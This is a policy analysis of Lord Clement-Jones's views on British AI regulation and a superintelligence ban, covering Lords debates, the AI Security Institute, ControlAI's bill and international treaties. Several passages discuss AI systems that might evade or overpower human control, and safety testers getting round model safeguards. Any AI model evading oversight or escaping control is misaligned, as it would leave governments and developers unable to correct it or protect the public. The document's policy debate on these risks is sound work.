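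Lord Harper, a Conservative former minister, opposed a single AI regulator, and his colleague Lord Markham thought it impossible for one body to cover fields as different as health and defence. Clement-Jones spoke after Harper but did not respond to him. Harper's and Clement-Jones's positions are closer than they sound, because Clement-Jones has backed a central authority that would work alongside sector regulators, and Harper said he would support a short law requiring those regulators to adopt common principles, which is more than the government was offering.

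Lord Young of Acton, another Conservative, argued that red tape favours large companies with compliance departments over "scrappy upstarts", and that heavy rules would lose Britain its place as third in the world in AI. Clement-Jones did not answer him directly either, but has said elsewhere that regulation should be proportionate and that sandboxes let companies innovate safely. This only partly meets the objection. If strictness depends on the risk to people, a start-up that sells hiring software needs much the same checks as a large rival, because a biased ranking from either does the same harm.

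Clement-Jones said in his May 2025 keynote that clear rules in line with global standards make it easier for companies to expand abroad (Taylor Wessing). Young would instead start with a trade agreement with the United States based on American free-speech principles.

### What the polls say

Clement-Jones relies on polling by the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of data and AI on society. He told the June debate that 89% of the public support an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers. CIR Magazine's *Public support independent AI regulation* reports the same figure from a nationally representative survey. The institute published the survey in December 2025, one day after the technology minister effectively ruled out a general AI bill for the foreseeable future, according to Hersey (2025).

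He also said that 48% reject lighter rules as a way to keep pace with other countries, so opinion looks more divided when the question mentions international competition. In July he told ministers that nine in ten people wanted mandatory standards, but he seems to have stretched the 89% figure, which was about a regulator.

In an earlier survey in 2024, 72% of respondents said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up ten percentage points from 2022–23, according to Global Government Forum's *Great public expectations*. This is better evidence that regulation builds trust, as he argues, than anything reviewers found in his book, although people who expect to feel more comfortable with AI will not necessarily use it more.

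### The human rights committee and the government's answer

On 14 September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, called for a dedicated AI law. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the committee describes existing law as "patchy and confused" and objects that developers can pass liability to the organisations that use their systems, even though those organisations are often less able to spot the risks.

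The committee's proposals resemble his in several ways, including risk-based duties along the whole supply chain, mandatory transparency and better routes to redress. On other points it goes further, calling for a single statutory regulator, outright bans on some uses and official approval before anyone supplies or uses a system that poses a high risk to human rights. The EU Act, by contrast, lets most suppliers of standalone high-risk systems assess their own systems. *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the committee still thought the Act "may provide a useful point of departure" for defining companies' duties.

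The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, seemed to leave the door open. Narayan (2026) told a Commons committee chair on 23 September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Its reply to the human rights committee was due on 14 November. The government published it on 20 November and again stressed the role of existing regulators, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). (Campaigners writing to the Prime Minister on 1 December, in Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), believed that no reply had yet appeared.)

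On 30 November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told senior MPs that common international principles should come before a British AI bill. He hopes to agree these principles at the G20 summit in November 2027, though he accepted that governments might need to introduce some safeguards sooner. The government has set no date for a bill.

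## What does he say about frontier AI and international agreement?

Clement-Jones supports an international ban on developing superintelligence, by which he means AI that surpasses human intelligence across all domains. The ban would last until scientists broadly agree on how to develop it safely and the public supports doing so.

He was much less worried in July 2023, when the Lords debated advanced AI. According to Hansard's *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Debate*, he told peers to separate hype from reality. He said more than 1,000 technologists had called for a moratorium on AI development that March, and another 1,000 had just declared AI a force for good. Most of the risks he listed, such as biased systems, live facial recognition, misinformation and deepfakes, already existed. He thought the most pressing challenge was to build public trust. He mentioned artificial general intelligence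 (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks, only when he asked the minister whether Britain should regulate before it arrived. He credited the idea of regulating early to other peers.

That October, a week before the Bletchley Park summit, he quoted the computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that sandwich shops face more regulations than AI companies do. The minister replied that nobody yet understood AI well enough to regulate it without acting prematurely, according to Hansard.

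By January 2026 he was far more alarmed. On 8 January he spoke in a debate prompted by a warning from the head of MI5 about AI systems that might evade human control. Hansard's *AI Systems* (2026) records him asking for binding legislation "ahead of AGI or superintelligence". He kept his older concerns, and in the same speech he wanted the government to define safety broadly enough to include financial, social and mental health risks.

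### The Red Lines call

In that speech Clement-Jones also said he had signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines. The call, launched at the UN General Assembly in September 2025, urges governments to agree by the end of 2026 on international red lines, which would prohibit certain AI uses, behaviours or developments.

Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, secured a debate on a moratorium for 29 January, and Lord Clement-Jones used it to explain why he had joined the Global Call. In Hansard's *Superintelligent AI* (2026), he says the signatories want to prohibit superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" on safety and "strong public buy-in". He seems to have confused two documents, because those conditions come from the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published a month after the Global Call. The Global Call leaves governments to choose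 the red lines. The speech makes clear that he supports the ban, but he was wrong to attribute that position to everyone who signed the Global Call.

### His argument for controlling development

The speech of 29 January contains his fullest argument on superintelligence:

1. The major AI companies are trying to build superintelligence, and many experts think they could do so within five to ten years.
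2. Nobody has a method for containing or controlling AI that is smarter than people.
3. Rules on how people use AI will fail once a system is more intelligent than its regulator.
4. Governments therefore have to control how companies develop such systems, and not just how customers use them.

Few people dispute what the companies are aiming for, but they disagree about the timing. In the same debate Lord Tarassenko, a crossbench peer, said general AI was at the lowest of five levels on a Google DeepMind scale, roughly that of an unskilled person, and that experts disagree widely about how soon it will reach the top level (Hansard, 2026). Clement-Jones's forecast looks more plausible now than it did then. In November the Prime Minister warned that AI development might soon involve little or no human work, and Anthropic has estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research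 and development in August.

The claim that no control method exists has strong support. In a letter to the Prime Minister dated 29 November, the leaders of the AI Security Institute wrote that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend (Faisal, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, 2026). The institute also said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

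Clement-Jones's own evidence was weaker. He cited a cyber-espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025, but people working for a state directed it, so it is an example of misuse rather than of AI escaping control. He also said that Anthropic's chief executive admits to understanding only 3% of how current systems work. There is no agreed way to measure this, so the figure means little more than that his understanding is limited.

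His point about regulators is less convincing. A financial regulator does not have to be cleverer than every trader, as long as it can inspect firms and punish those who break the rules. Superintelligence would be different if the company responsible could not control it either, but that repeats the previous claim. A simpler objection to point-of-use regulation is that a developer can run a dangerous model internally for months before it has any customers. No bank or hospital is using the model during that time, so their regulators have nothing to oversee.

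If these claims are right, they justify some control over development, but not necessarily a ban. Governments could license developers or make them prove that a model is safe before release, and Clement-Jones mentioned both ideas with approval. He has not said who would decide when the conditions for lifting a ban had been met, or how they would measure public support. If experts keep disagreeing as much as they do now, a temporary ban could become permanent.

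### What ministers said

On 8 January Clement-Jones interrupted the government whip, Lord Leong, to ask whether regulating AI only where people use it gave developers "a free pass". Leong replied that AI has several layers, including infrastructure, data and models, and asked which of them the government should regulate. He said ministers were still working out the best approach.

The EU already puts duties on the developers of general-purpose models. Deciding which models are powerful enough to need the strictest rules is harder, because any fixed threshold will quickly become outdated.

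On 26 January Clement-Jones asked how ministers could claim to take superintelligence seriously when they had not published their promised consultation. Baroness Lloyd of Effra said she would not speculate about future legislation, according to Hansard's *Superintelligent AI Debate* (2026). He could fairly hold Labour to its manifesto promise here, because it covered the companies trying to build such systems.

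Narayan, the AI minister, gave a different answer in the autumn. He said Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because the country lacks the energy and data centres to build it and because copyright law makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) quotes John Buyers of the law firm CMS, who thought Narayan was overstating the legal position. Developers can train on material they own or license, and those who infringe copyright usually face a civil claim, not prosecution. British copyright law also doesn't stop anyone from building superintelligence abroad.

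### The AI Security Institute's powers

Clement-Jones complains that the AI Security Institute has "advisory powers only". It tests models under voluntary agreements with their developers and cannot demand access to a model or stop a company from releasing one. He also objected when the government renamed it from the AI Safety Institute, which he said muddled two different ideas.

In June 2026, he gave the Lords the example of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos models. He said the institute had found ways around their safeguards before the public launch, including weaknesses that could let users extract instructions for making dangerous substances. He complained, in the extract on Westminster Brief's *Lord Clement-Jones*, that the release went ahead anyway. This shows that the institute had no veto, but Anthropic may still have acted on the findings. Companies often use such tests to fix weaknesses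 before launch, and few safeguards withstand every attack.

Ministers defend the voluntary system by pointing to its results. By January the institute had tested more than 30 models, and Lloyd called close collaboration with the companies "the best way to proceed". Tarassenko wanted the government to consult on giving the institute a basis in law and compelling companies to open their models for testing. Speakers at an event in Parliament in September also wanted the institute to have a basis in law, according to *UK needs regulation to tackle superintelligent AI, researchers, lawmakers say* (Figueiredo, 2026).

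If testing were compulsory, frontier developers, most of which are American, could respond by releasing models elsewhere first or sharing less than they do now. But a voluntary system is least dependable in the cases where testing matters most, because a company with a worrying model and a rival close behind has good reason to skip the test.

### The ControlAI campaign and the Sobel bill

ControlAI, a non-profit group that campaigns against superintelligence, lists Clement-Jones among the parliamentary supporters of its *Campaign Statement*. The *Campaign Statement* says that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security" and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful AI. It does not call for a ban, so its supporters do not necessarily want one. Viscount Camrose, the former minister who disliked hasty rules, is also on the list.

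Clement-Jones put the campaign's support at more than 100 parliamentarians in January, and Fortune (2026) reported more than 125 in July. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, an analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum, says the group began with no contacts in December 2024 and had about three full-time policy advisers in Britain. It credits them with leading the effort behind two Lords debates. Hunt thanked the group for its support when he opened the one on 29 January. The sudden run of speeches on superintelligence was partly the work of a well-organised campaign, though that does not make the peers' arguments wrong.

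On 8 September 2026, Alex Sobel, a Labour MP and another supporter, introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to ban superintelligence. ControlAI's earlier *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence as a system that could seriously damage British security because it is able to overpower or evade the government, armed forces, intelligence services or police. This definition is easier to apply than Clement-Jones's because nobody would have to show that the system outperforms people at everything.

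The draft would make it a crime to develop such a system intentionally or recklessly, punishable by up to life imprisonment. Companies could be fined £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. The draft would also ban the automation of AI research, require precautions against skills such as hacking and manipulation, and make designated suppliers of computing power keep a register of their customers. Several leading companies already use AI heavily in their research, so the ban on automation could affect them long before anyone built a superintelligence.

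On 11 September more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, in support of the bill. Stan (2026), in *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban*, names only a few of the signatories. Clement-Jones is not among those named, but he may have signed.

*UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the government refused to back the bill but said it was "exploring" narrower action on national security risks. The bill was due to have its second reading on 13 November, but without government support it had little chance of becoming law.

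### Standards, China and the Council of Europe convention

Clement-Jones has supported international coordination for much longer than he has supported a ban. In 2023 he argued that British developers who wanted to operate abroad would have to follow EU rules and American risk standards anyway, so Britain should help make the systems compatible.

In his book, he favours cooperating with China on AI safety despite wider tensions between China and the West. In January 2026 he told the Lords that Britain lagged behind "even China's regulation" of public-facing generative AI. The comparison is limited because China's rules are also used to censor what chatbots say, but it undercuts the idea that Britain's main rivals leave AI unregulated.

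The treaty he presses for most often is the Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, which Britain signed in September 2024 but has not ratified. He has an interest in its success because he worked as a consultant to the Council's AI committee. On 3 February 2026 he told the Lords that the convention would bind Britain to make its use of AI compatible with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and would add duties on risk management, transparency and remedies. He asked when Britain would ratify it. According to Hansard's *AI Superintelligence Debate* (2026), Leong replied by listing the international bodies Britain works with, but gave no date.

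Clement-Jones asked again on 23 June. He also asked whether Britain should now champion binding international obligations, saying voluntary commitments had "clearly failed". Lloyd gave no date either. She said the convention creates no new human rights obligations and lets each country choose how to apply it, including through sector regulators (Hansard).

Both descriptions are fair. The convention is legally binding, but flexible enough for Britain to ratify it without passing the cross-sector law he wants. It would do little about superintelligence, because it excludes national defence, gives governments wide discretion over private companies and bans no particular kind of AI. Ratification would better protect people affected by AI decisions, but he would still need another treaty for the red lines.

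### Autonomous weapons

Clement-Jones had already worked on narrower limits as a member of the Lords committee on AI in weapon systems. Its December 2023 report, "Proceed with Caution", urged the government to keep weapons under human control at every stage of their life. It also called for international efforts to prohibit AI in nuclear command, control and communications, which is in effect a red line. The committee wanted Britain to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons, but the government declined.

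It was a joint report, so it is hard to tell how much of it was his. But defence clearly still worries him. In January 2026 he said he was "increasingly alarmed about our trajectory", particularly in defence.

### The Montreal Protocol as a precedent

Clement-Jones cites the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, to show that countries can act quickly against a shared threat. He told the Lords that every country had signed it within two years, during the Cold War.

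That is wrong, because only 46 parties signed the protocol, including the European Economic Community. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after richer countries agreed to help poorer ones pay for the change. Membership became universal only in 2009, 22 years after the protocol was agreed.

A more modest version of his claim is true. Countries can move fast if the biggest producers want to. The treaty took effect in January 1989, less than 16 months after it was agreed, and both the United States and the Soviet Union had joined by then.

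But protecting the ozone layer was easier in several ways. The harmful substances were known chemicals that inspectors could identify and count, whereas experts still disagree about what superintelligence is. Manufacturers could develop substitutes and go on selling refrigerators and aerosols, while a company that gives up superintelligence has no obvious replacement to sell. Countries also didn't expect these chemicals to help them win a war, as they might with superintelligence.

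The closest thing in AI to those chemicals may be the advanced chips that developers use to train models. Chips are physical objects, few companies can make the best ones, and governments can track large sales. The customer registers in ControlAI's draft bill rely on this, though registers in Britain alone would reveal little about what companies do in America or China.

Hunt preferred arms control as a precedent. He cited a Cold War nuclear treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention, which more than 98% of countries have ratified. These treaties are a closer parallel in that they dealt with military rivalry, but the weapons already existed when governments negotiated, so everyone knew what they were giving up.

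### Would America and China agree?

Baroness Neville-Jones, a Conservative peer, thought a moratorium "highly desirable" but impossible in the short term, because the United States would not regulate AI while Donald Trump was president. Lord Brooke of Alverthorpe, a Labour peer, said in June that any agreement depends on China and on an America that wants to lead the world. Clement-Jones accepted in January that the United States had rejected moratoria. He also criticised Britain for not signing the declaration that 60 countries, including China but not the United States, signed at the Paris AI summit in February 2025.

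Lord Browne of Ladyton, a former defence secretary who sat on the weapons committee with Clement-Jones, has answered this objection more directly than he has. Browne (2026) argues that no state has an interest in a technology that nobody can control, so all governments should in principle be able to agree on a ban. His argument depends on governments believing that superintelligence would be uncontrollable. If either American or Chinese leaders think they could keep control of it, they have a reason to race. Lord Markham, a Conservative, gave that reason when he said that superintelligence is probably "a winner-takes-all world".

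Markham also feared that North Korea or al-Qaeda could build it in secret while the West held back, because it needs fewer resources than a nuclear weapon and is easier to hide. This is hard to reconcile with Narayan's remark that Britain itself lacks the energy and data centres to build it. Cheating by a major power is a more realistic danger, and Clement-Jones has not explained how a treaty would detect it. He has not proposed a ban that Britain would observe alone, so Markham's attack on a "one-sided moratorium" does not apply to his position.

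Some American politicians support binding limits on advanced AI. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026). But they do not speak for the administration, and a treaty would need its agreement.

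### The Manchester Compact

As late as September, the British government described its international work mainly as sharing research and information. On 30 November Burnham went further and proposed a "Manchester Compact", his name for the principles he wants the G20 to agree. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
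- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and that bad actors cannot get hold of it.

Clement-Jones does not appear to have responded publicly in the first days after the announcement, but much of the announcement matches what he has asked for. Burnham accepts that humans must always keep control of AI and that the danger lies in how companies develop it. The AI Security Institute is to publish proposals for international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

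But the proposal does not ban superintelligence, and Burnham has not said whether the compact would be legally binding. He has offered AI companies the institute's help and asked them to be open, but has not given the institute any power to compel them.
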